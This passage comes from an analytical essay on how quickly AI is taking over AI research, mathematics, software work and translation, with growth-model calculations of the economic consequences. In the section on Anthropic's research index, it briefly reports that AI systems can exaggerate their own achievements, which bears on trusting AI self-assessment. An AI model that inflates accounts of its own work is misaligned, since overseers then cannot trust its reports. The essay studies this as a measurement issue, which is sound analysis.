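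Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their test was limited. It covered two papers and five runs, including trial runs, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software produced nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that the software caused them. The standard was also high, since many papers by people don't get into leading conferences either. But the reviewers judged that the papers fell well short of it. One of them, David Africa, called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand".

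Both tests used models that their makers have since replaced, so neither shows what the best AI could do at the end of 2026. Newer models still seem to fall short on everyday research work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including planning research projects, and judged it by the standard expected of people. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

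### How much of the work AI leads

According to the index that Anthropic published in September 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of it fully autonomously.

The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, much like the levels for self-driving cars. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the levels. At AL0, the lowest, AI isn't involved. At higher levels, AI assists, collaborates and then leads. At AL4, AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. At AL5, it needs no people. More than 90% of the work was at the collaborative level or higher.

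To build the index, Anthropic took about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal work logs, messages and documents for July 2026. It grouped them into 542 categories, some nested inside others. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude assigned the level. The second Claude may catch the first one's mistakes, or it may make the same ones. Epoch AI's test also showed that AI can exaggerate its own achievements. It would help if people rated a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's answers. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measures.

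The index allows a rough comparison with the automation rate in Jones and Tonetti's model. If a task counts as automated once AI leads it, the share left to people fell from about 99% to 74% in six months. That is an annual rate of 44%, compared with 1.7% a year for American private business since 2000. But if a task counts as automated only when nobody has to supervise it, the rate was zero.

Neither zero nor 44% is right for a growth model. Zero is too low because supervising the work takes much less time than doing it. But supervision still takes some time, and Wilmers and colleagues found that attention had already become scarce at Anthropic, so 44% is too high. A better measure would be the number of hours people spend on each finished project.

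The speed of the change is also hard to project forward. Going from 1% to 26% takes nearly five doublings, and two more would bring the figure to 104%, so the early pace can't last. Part of the jump may also have come from a modest improvement that let Claude lead many kinds of task at once, if it was already close to leading them in February. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated the same data, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, and found that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. That is possible, but it assumes AI will take over the last tasks about as easily as the first ones, which the evidence on research taste gives good reason to doubt.

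### How much faster research has become

If people were a tight bottleneck, AI could take over a lot of the work without speeding up progress much. METR therefore looked at how quickly Anthropic's models are improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but did provide free use of its models. METR saw test scores for unreleased models but didn't try the models itself.

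Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks with clear answers, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that since October 2025 the score had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about the benchmarks, and that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

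The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The first explanation would mean that the real acceleration was smaller.

The speed-up may have causes other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain it, but thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. If progress had doubled in speed, the other factors alone would have made it about 1.2 times as fast as before.

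In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect, estimating on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave these estimates very little weight. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of a staff survey, partly because people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic also expects that the true gain in March 2026 was somewhat below the fourfold increase in output its researchers reported at the time.

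Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, overall progress might be only twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, the whole process goes twice as fast if AI makes 55% of it 12 times faster and doesn't speed up the other 45%, such as waiting for training runs. Anthropic would then be close to a ceiling, because even instant work on the 55% would make the whole process only 2.2 times as fast. METR foresaw no such bottleneck in the coming year, so either employees overestimate their own speed-up, which seems likely, or the other 45% can shrink as well.

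Estimates of how much personal productivity speeds up progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic as estimating that doubling the speed of progress this way would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it had observed. The article's own guess is that staff would have to work about five times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, a fivefold speed-up doubles the pace if it applies to 63% of the process, and a fortyfold one (ten times the 4x in the title) does so if it applies to 51%. A small disagreement about how much of research consists of waiting can therefore produce a very large difference in forecasts.

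Anthropic said that it withheld much of METR's evidence to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to say which of its conclusions depended on the withheld evidence, and it noted that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing all of it might therefore not settle the matter, but it would let other people assess the evidence themselves.

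In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version was less certain. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

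METR's estimate of the speedup in AI research should worry gradualists more than the 26% does. It is well above what the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected, which was that research would go only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. Research also got this much faster while people were still choosing the problems and checking the results.

### Which human tasks are shrinking

| Research work | What people still do | How fast their part is shrinking |
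|---|---|---|
| Writing and running code | Set goals and review some of the output | From nearly all of the code to less than 20% in about 15 months |
| Improving a result with a fixed score | Choose the goal and the score | AI went from below a skilled person's level to far above it in 11 months |
| Designing experiments for a given question | Most of the work when there is no clear score | Quickly where there is a score; unknown elsewhere |
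| Choosing the next step | Most of the good decisions | AI gained about 13 percentage points in five months, but only on moments when people had gone wrong |
| Deciding which results to trust | Check AI's claims | Unknown |
| Choosing the problem | Nearly everything | Hardly anyone has measured it |

The last row matters most to a gradualist whose argument relies on research taste. A person chose the problem in every one of these tests. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had six days and almost complete freedom, but even they started from a question that experts had thought worth several months of their own time.

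The ability to choose good research problems is hard to test because it takes a long time to find out which problems were good. One test would be to have researchers and AI each propose projects, fund a random selection from both lists, and ask judges a year later which results were most useful, without telling them who proposed what. But by then the AI in the test would be a year out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that even the research skills METR already tests are becoming harder to measure.

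Anthropic doubts that this gap in AI's abilities will hold back progress much. It argues that big new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is already good at. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended research and how much is improving a known score. If most of it is the second kind, AI development only occasionally needs the open-ended research that their agents failed at.

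Choosing projects and checking work seem to be becoming bottlenecks at Anthropic. Its employees now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue, and code review couldn't keep up once Claude was writing so much of the code. Anthropic responded by having Claude review every proposed change. When it tested this reviewer on old code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that later caused failures of its chatbot's website.

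## See how fast other cognitive work has passed to AI

AI research has only recently begun to pass to machines, and outsiders see little of it. Other fields have longer and more public records. In each, we can check how quickly AI learned to do the central task and how much output or employment changed afterwards. In mathematics, AI went from a gold-medal score in a school competition to one of the field's most famous open problems in 16 months. But fast progress on a task doesn't always change output or employment much. Machine translation came close to matching people nearly ten years ago, but the number of human translators has hardly changed.

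### Mathematics

Competition problems have known answers, and the people who set them expect a very good student to find those answers within hours. With research problems, nobody knows beforehand whether they can be solved or how long it will take. In September 2026, fourteen months after AI reached gold-medal standard, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

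Few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that forecasters on Metaculus expected one in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before the announcement. Some forecasts were probably out of date, so the real expectation was somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks this proof is better evidence than the earlier ones because people had named the Riemann hypothesis for decades beforehand as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Other famous problems that AI solved may just have happened to be easy for machines.

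Alpöge and Claude did different parts of the work. Alpöge had wanted to solve this problem since he was a student, and had learned whatever tools he thought it might need. The proof took about six weeks, starting from a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. In the account Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge had the idea of combining two quite different methods that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered the search towards a real setting that resembled the simplified one. Claude then supplied much of the technical argument, in an area of number theory that Alpöge did not know well. For example, the proof chains together many copies of a standard construction called a theta lift, and Claude suggested using about √X copies to study the primes up to X, or a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced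 me near the finish line".

It is hard to tell how much Alpöge's steering mattered. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt in which someone asked Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but found a related new result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. This suggests that direction from an expert helped, but Claude may also have improved between the two attempts. Nobody has published a comparison in which the same model works with the same computing power but without Alpöge's direction.

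The proof was much easier to trust because Alpöge released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. It had about 17 million lines, far too many for anyone to read, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people confirmed that Alpöge's files compiled without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib. Several separate programs then checked the logic. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one of them checked the whole proof in 28 minutes.

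Automatic checking probably helps during the search too, as it does when AI writes programs. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes much of the work of improving AI.

It is far too early to see any effect on mathematicians' employment, but their work has already changed. In *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems. It reached 265 pages within two days of the announcement, but still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove. A shorter Lean proof of 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November, which should help. McBurnett also quotes Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, who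 wants his field to focus less on producing proofs and more on digesting them.

Human understanding is now the slow step in mathematics, but it limits the field's output only if that output includes understanding. A mathematician who needs the Riemann hypothesis as one step in another proof can use it today without knowing why it is true. This is a warning to gradualists that people can remain the slowest part of a field without slowing the rest.

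### Software engineering

Software is a good test of human bottlenecks because few laws reserve the work for people. In many teams AI now writes nearly all the code, but the teams still employ engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, explain this with Narayanan's split between deciding, coding and delivering, which they call a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Deciding includes working out what customers need, and delivering includes testing the product, fitting it into customers' systems and maintaining it. They argue that AI compresses only the coding, and that better models alone will not automate deciding or delivering.

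If coding is about a third of the work, instant coding would cut a 30-day project to 20 days. The number of engineers companies need would then depend on how much software they want. They could produce the same amount as before with a third fewer engineers, or 50% more with all their current engineers. Employment figures therefore can't confirm coding's share of the work unless we also know how much more software gets finished.

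Narayanan wrote on his aisnakeoil account in September that teams whose code is almost all written by AI were shipping moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users and some new problems with code quality, maintenance and burnout. That fits a ceiling of 1.5 times, but he gave no figure for "moderately", and some people might use the word for a doubling, which would exceed the ceiling.

Employment records up to 2025 show no collapse. *The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026) reports that the United States had more software developers per head in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly, to about $148,000 a year. But AI took over much of the coding only during 2025 and 2026, so these figures are too early to be a good test of its effect on jobs.

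The 2026 data are more mixed. *美国就业市场整体下滑，但科技行业逆势增岗，软件开发岗最多* (CBINEWS, 2026) reports an analysis of official July figures by the industry association CompTIA, which found that technology companies added about 3,700 jobs in a month when the whole economy lost 73,000. But the number of people in technology occupations across all industries fell by about 26,000. Unemployment in those occupations was 2.8%, compared with 4.3% nationally, and employers were advertising for more software developers than for any other technology job. One month's figures can easily be noise. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that demand for engineers had stalled by November.

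Rachitsky's figures partly support the sandwich. Product managers, whose job is largely to decide what to build, were doing well, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But demand for designers, who also help decide what a product should be, was at a record low, so not everyone in the top layer seems safe.

The clearest change is among beginners. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that American software job listings had risen 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment of young developers had fallen 20%. Hollingsworth and Forster (2026), in *AI tooling replaces entry-level coders*, also describe a difficult market for new graduates, though smaller businesses are hiring some of them. This is roughly what we would expect if junior engineers mostly execute and senior ones mostly decide and deliver. It also makes low unemployment weak evidence that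 AI has had no effect, since the effect may show up as slower hiring, as Irwin and Brown (2026) point out about the whole economy in *1m+ missing jobs*.

So Narayanan and Kapoor are right that near-total automation of coding hasn't caused mass layoffs. Their stronger claim, that the outer layers will stay hard to automate as models improve, has much less support. Testing and maintenance belong to the delivery layer, and a computer can check much of both. Instant coding alone would cut the 30-day project to 20 days. If AI also halved the time spent on deciding and delivering, the project would take 10.

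I am also cautious about extending their argument to other jobs. In an excerpt quoted by Willison (2026), they suggest that most professions are even better protected than software because they are regulated. But software engineers have also been protected by enormous demand, which few other professions can count on. In his keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan estimates that employment in software has grown roughly 10,000-fold while successive waves of tools each made programmers nearly ten times as productive.

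### Radiology and translation

About ten years ago Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, predicted that radiologists would be more or less extinct within five years. Narayanan says that their numbers have grown instead and that they use AI enthusiastically.

Demand explains part of this. If AI halves the time a radiologist needs for each scan and doctors then order twice as many scans, hospitals need just as many radiologists. Regulation and liability also matter, because however well the software reads scans, a hospital can't easily replace the doctor who signs the report and answers for a missed tumour. AI's unreliability may be another good reason to keep the doctor. Narayanan points out that an AI with 70% accuracy might handle the same 70% of cases correctly every time, or might fail unpredictably on any case. A hospital could safely give the first kind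 of AI its own share of the work, but someone would have to check everything the second kind did. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

Translation is a better test of demand than radiology, because no law requires a human translator for most texts. Narayanan says that translators' employment has stayed more or less stable and is forecast to remain so for another decade. His main explanation is that there is no limit to how much people could translate, or into how many languages. Liability probably protects some of the work, such as contracts and medical documents, where a mistake can be expensive. He gives no figures that would show how much each cause contributes, for translators or for radiologists.

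Employment can also stay stable while machines do almost all of the work. Suppose translators produce as many words as they did ten years ago, but cheap machine translation has made the total a hundred times larger. People would do only 1% of the translation, although nobody had lost a job. Output could grow that much only because it no longer depended on people. Stable employment among translators is therefore good evidence against mass unemployment, but it isn't evidence that human tasks hold back output, which the gradualist argument needs.

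### Surges or a broad rise

These fields might be unusual, so it would help to know how AI improves across many kinds of work. METR measures the length of the tasks AI can do by the time a skilled person would need. In its original results, published in 2025, the length of task that the best models completed half the time was doubling about every seven months. Success also fell steeply as tasks got longer. On this evidence, AI progress on tasks of a given length comes in a surge, and models may go from nearly always failing at day-long tasks to nearly always succeeding in a few years.

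In April 2026 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology challenged this picture. MIT FutureTech announced the study in *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), and *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026; revised in July) gives the full results.

The researchers started with the 18,786 work tasks in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and kept the 63% where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. GPT-5 then turned each task into short, realistic assignments that contained all the necessary information. The published results cover 12,078 assignments from 6,648 tasks. They gave each assignment to five of 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation scored the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score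 of 7 meant that a manager could use the answer without edits.

Across all the models, 60% of answers reached that standard. About 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The pooled results fit a simple formula for the chance of a usable answer:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀T)),

where T is the number of minutes a person would need. It gives 68% for a ten-minute task and 57% for a ten-hour one, so making a task sixty times longer costs only 11 percentage points.

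The important number is the slope of 0.27, which measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues calculate a slope of 1.08 from METR's data. The table shows what each slope means for a model that succeeds at some task half the time.

| Length of task | Success with METR's slope | Success with MIT's slope |
|---|---|---|
| Same length | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times longer | 25% | 43% |
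| 100 times longer | 10% | 37% |

The choice of tasks probably best explains the difference. METR mostly used software and research problems with definite answers, where one mistake can ruin the result, while a slightly flawed report may still be usable. Mertens and colleagues also considered whether people had misjudged how long the tasks take, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the gap. Careless scoring could also flatten the curve, so they discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected.

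Progress in the MIT study was still quick. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The failure rate was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If we treated the failure rate as the share of work left to people, the automation rate would be 22–27% a year, compared with the 1.7% that Jones and Tonetti estimated from the past. Real automation will be slower, because companies don't hand over a task as soon as a model can do it.

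Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, AI will give usable answers to most of these tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030, and will do better than an average person 78–91% of the time. They regard these figures as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

They also report that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate was doubling every 2.7 months. This is much faster than METR's figure, mostly because the slope is so flat. When length makes little difference to success, a small improvement lets AI do much longer tasks at the same success rate. With METR's slope, the same rate of improvement would double the length only about every 11 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

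A broad rise is not obviously better news for gradualists. AI improves slowly at each task, which gives the people who do it some warning, but it also reaches any given standard on different tasks at about the same time. Suppose employers stop checking an AI's work once it succeeds 95% of the time. By my calculation from the MIT trend, AI would reach that rate on six-minute tasks around 2030 and on five-day tasks about two and a half years later. On METR's original trend, the gap would be about six years. With the shorter gap, workers whose tasks were automated first would have less time to move to other cognitive work before AI could do that too. Mertens and colleagues warn that people may find it difficult to escape automation this way.

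### Work that is hard to check

The MIT study covers a lot of work that computers can't grade, including management and social services, and AI did about as well there as elsewhere. This counts against the idea that AI is useful only where a machine can check the answer. AI did worst in legal work, at 50%. It was also below average in computing and mathematics, at 56%, perhaps because the models had to answer in at most 700 words and couldn't run code.

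But the people scoring the answers judged whether a manager would accept them, and nobody found out whether the advice worked. A plan for reorganising a sales team can look excellent and still lose customers. The assignments also left out most of what Narayanan and Kapoor call deciding, since someone had already chosen the problem and gathered the information. Whole jobs are much harder for AI, and MIT FutureTech's own announcement mentions findings that it was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects.

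The Riemann proof is more informative about judgement because it involved Alpöge's choice of direction. Nobody could have checked that choice when he made it, but six weeks later the finished proof showed that it had been a good one. Developers can use outcomes like that to train an AI's judgement as well as its technique. I therefore expect AI to learn judgement soonest where people find out quickly and clearly whether a decision was right. This weakens the gradualist case where it relies on human judgement in mathematics, or in parts of AI research where a training run gives a clear score within weeks. The case is stronger for decisions such as which product to build or which theorems are worth proving, where feedback is slower and less clear.

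## Recalculate economic growth if cognitive work is automated quickly

In Jones and Tonetti's historical simulation, machines take over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. AI is learning cognitive tasks much faster than that. We can use the weak-links formula to estimate how much growth would rise if firms automated most cognitive work within a few years while people kept doing the physical work. We keep σ at 0.3 and change one other assumption at a time. The estimates are new calculations that Jones and Tonetti did not publish.

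### Automating a larger share

In the earlier calculation with σ = 0.3, perfect automation raised output by 19% when it covered a third of spending and by 35% when it covered half. If it covers two-thirds, which is roughly labour's whole share of income, output rises by 60%. So even if machines did everything that people now do, in unlimited amounts, output would rise by only that much unless the economy also had more of the buildings and equipment it already uses for other things.

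The gains are small partly because the formula leaves displaced workers idle. Suppose an economy has six equally important tasks and 60 workers, ten on each task. AI takes over three of the tasks and does them in unlimited amounts. If the 30 displaced workers stop working, output rises by 35%. If they move to the other three tasks and work as well as the people already there, each of those tasks has 20 workers and produces twice as much. Total output is then 2 × 1.35, or 2.7 times what it was.

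More generally, when AI takes over a share s of the tasks, the number of people on each remaining task rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Multiplying this by the earlier gain gives

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)) × 1/(1 − s) = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ)).

At σ = 0.3, letting people move raises the exponent from 0.43 to 1.43. The table shows total output as a multiple of its starting level, for an economy of equal tasks that were all done by people at the start.

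| Share of tasks automated | Displaced workers stay idle | Displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.19 | 1.8 |
| 1/2 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 2/3 | 1.60 | 4.8 |

### Five years of fast growth

If AI automates half of the remaining tasks in five years, the automation rate x is about 14% a year, compounded continuously. Growth is x/(1 − σ), which also appears in Jones and Tonetti's approximation for Φ. This gives growth of about 20% a year, or 22% compounded annually. With the historical automation rate of 1.7%, the same formula gives 2.4%, which is close to the historical growth rate of the American economy.

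Growth stays high only until AI has automated all the cognitive tasks. If that happens in year five and machines then take over physical tasks at the historical rate, growth falls back to about 2.4%. If they take over physical tasks at 4% a year, the rate in the computer industry, growth is just under 6%. Growth of 10% would require machines to take over half of the remaining physical work about every ten years. McCluskey, who expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, writes on Bayesian Investor that Jones's model should produce his forecast if given his assumptions. It would do so only if machines took over half of the remaining human work about every four years.

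The 20% figure also depends on the generous assumptions that machines do their tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, and that displaced workers immediately find physical jobs and do them as well as anyone. An accountant, for example, would immediately become a competent electrician. In practice, few people make such a move. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that when unemployed Americans from cognitive occupations found work in the 2010s, only 19% found it outside those occupations.

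The assumption about capital matters even more. In an economy where people do everything by hand, a shortage of buildings or machinery can't limit output. In the real economy, capital, cognitive work and physical work each take about a third of spending. If the amount of capital stays the same, output rises by only the 48% calculated earlier. Output would reach 2.7 times its old level only if capital grew by the same proportion.

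The next table spreads these gains over different periods. It gives the yearly growth that comes from automating all cognitive work, and nothing else.

| Time to automate all cognitive work | Workers idle, capital fixed | Workers move, capital fixed | Workers move, capital keeps pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.5% | 8% | 22% |
| 10 years | 1.8% | 4% | 10% |
| 20 years | 0.9% | 2% | 5% |

So a forecast of AI's abilities isn't enough to predict a growth rate. Two people could agree that AI will do all cognitive work within ten years, but one could expect it to add 2% a year to growth and the other 10%.

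### The case for 4–5%

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect an explosion in what AI can do, and think it has already started. But in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they argue that economic growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they aren't making a forecast.

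They suggest estimating how rich a country will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. If it will be twice as rich, growth is 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make it ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This is a good way to catch careless predictions, but it is weak evidence about AI because our sense of what is plausible comes from living in economies that grow at about 2%.

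Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows an explosion. Normally, each extra machine adds less than the last, because there are only so many people to work with it. If machines can do the people's jobs too, that limit disappears. But they argue that double-digit growth requires five things to happen together:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever machines now produce.
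3. Somebody can afford the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
5. AI automates research, so technology itself improves explosively.

The second condition, the least obvious, matters because an input's share of spending falls as it becomes abundant. Suppose cognitive work accounts for a third of spending and its output rises tenfold, and nothing else changes. At σ = 0.3, its share of spending falls to about a quarter of one per cent, so further improvements add almost nothing to GDP. Aghion and colleagues had already shown that this effect can keep growth steady even when automation is nearly complete.

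However, it isn't clear that all five conditions are necessary. The table above shows growth of 22% for five years without any automation of research. The fifth condition matters for lasting growth, because the physical bottlenecks still have to be solved once the cognitive ones are gone.

### Physical work

Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* gives the simplest objection to explosive growth, that most jobs involve doing something in the physical world. Automating every remote job would greatly raise output, but probably wouldn't cause explosive growth by itself.

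The economist Pascual Restrepo reached a very different conclusion about the long run in a 2025 working paper. In Restrepo's model, AI can do any human task if it has enough computing power. Machines eventually do all the work that growth depends on, wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) changes one assumption of Restrepo's model, supposing that physical tasks need far more computing power than cognitive ones and that machines may never be able to do some of them. If people must always do at least one essential physical task, labour keeps a positive share of income however much computing power the economy has.

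Bara illustrates this with an economy that depends equally on cognitive and physical work. Replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as replacing an hour of cognitive work, and computing power grows by about 22% a year. AI can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years, and labour's share of income falls to half. People keep the physical work for another 80 years. If computing power doubled every year instead, this gap would be only 23 years.

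Neither date is a forecast. Bara's introduction puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² operations per second, but the example uses the same number as the total for a whole year, which is about 30 million times less. Correcting that alone would bring the automation of physical work forward from year 92 to about year six. The example also has a workforce of only half a million people, and correcting that would push the date back.

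Bara's model also gives gradualists less support than it seems to. It uses a Cobb–Douglas formula, which sets σ to 1, so plentiful cognitive work can make up for scarce physical work much more easily than in Jones and Tonetti's model. In Bara's growth equation, the growth of computing power in the example would raise output by 10% a year even while people did all the physical work. The physical bottleneck protects wages in this model, but it doesn't keep growth slow. To predict slow growth, a gradualist has to assume both a lasting physical bottleneck and a low σ.

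### Capital, resources and customers

Factories, vehicles and power stations take time and money to build. Korinek and colleagues assume that the American capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of output and that 5% of it wears out each year. For capital to grow as fast as output, the country would then have to invest about a quarter of its output at 2% growth, about half at 10% and 87% at 20%. The assumption that capital keeps pace looks like the least realistic one behind the five-year boom. Firms could make this easier by running existing plants day and night, borrowing from abroad or using AI to design cheaper equipment, but people would still have to accept a huge shift from consumption to investment.

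The data centre boom gives a small preview. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because the country imports most of the equipment. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brings the estimate to 0.6%. The economy was already at full employment, so the extra demand has pushed up interest rates and made it harder to finance things like housing. Furman thinks AI is also starting to raise productivity, but calls the signs small and debatable.

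Some inputs are harder to expand than factories. FAI's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises models in which AI replaces all labour and people can produce more of every other input. Explosive growth follows almost automatically in such models because no input is fixed. People can't produce more land and ores in this way, and they may not be able to expand energy supply quickly either if power stations and grids take years to build.

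Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) replies that people who raise such limits rarely calculate how much growth the limits would allow. We can calculate this with the weak-links formula. Suppose resources that nobody can expand account for 5% of spending, and everything else becomes unlimited. At σ = 0.3, output could rise to 3.6 times its present level, which would stop an explosion early. At σ = 0.5, it could rise to 20 times its present level, which would leave room for more than thirty years of growth at 10%. So Erdil and Besiroglu are right that pointing to a fixed resource doesn't settle much until somebody estimates how easily the economy can use less of it.

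Extra workers don't shorten waiting times, such as those in clinical trials. The smaller gains in the tables therefore apply to any process limited by waiting, even if retraining goes well.

Automation could also limit growth by reducing demand. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an article in Imas's newsletter, quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued that an economy of mass-market producers must decline once automation spreads far enough, because the people who lose their wages are also the people who buy the products. But automation also creates income for the owners of the machines, who can spend it or invest it in more machines. Demand falls short if they do neither, or if firms see too few customers to justify building new plants. This is a better reason to expect uneven growth than a permanent limit on it.

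### Can AI build its way past physical limits?

These calculations assume that physical work stays the same while cognitive work is automated quickly. Critics of the gradualist view think that automating cognitive work would speed up changes in physical work too. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI that can do the work of human researchers would probably compress decades of technological development into years or months. They also discuss an "industrial explosion", in which automated factories and robots produce more factories and robots.

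Software is part of what limits robots, and writing it is cognitive work. Better software makes robots useful in more factories, including the ones that make robots. Abundant AI engineers can also redesign parts that are expensive or break too often, and plan new factories. Each of these improvements makes later physical work cheaper.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast an economy could grow once it no longer needed human workers. The essay uses American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to calculate how quickly the economy could make a copy of itself. It assumes full automation but no other improvement in technology. Under these assumptions, the economy could double in about a year if production concentrated on the industries that matter most for copying.

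That is much faster than the figures for capital in the whole economy suggest. With capital worth 3.5 years of output, a country that invested everything it produced could grow by only 24% a year, and would take about three years to double. The self-copying economy could grow faster if the people running it chose to invest mainly in machinery and power, and to build few of the houses, shops and offices that make up much of today's capital.

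Even with a one-year doubling time, the economy could take much longer than a year to transform. If the automated sector started at 0.1% of the size of today's economy, it would reach about 3% after five years and 50% after nine, and it would match the rest of the economy in the tenth year. For most of that time, it would add very little to total output.

Readers have raised objections in the comments on *AI Industrial Takeoff*, another posting of the same essay. One doubts that four hours of battery storage could make solar power reliable enough. Another thinks the world's oil could never support an economy ten times as large. A third expects interest rates to soar as AI firms compete for capital, which would hurt indebted households and other industries. Engineers may find substitutes for the materials in the first two objections, but the third would apply even if they did.

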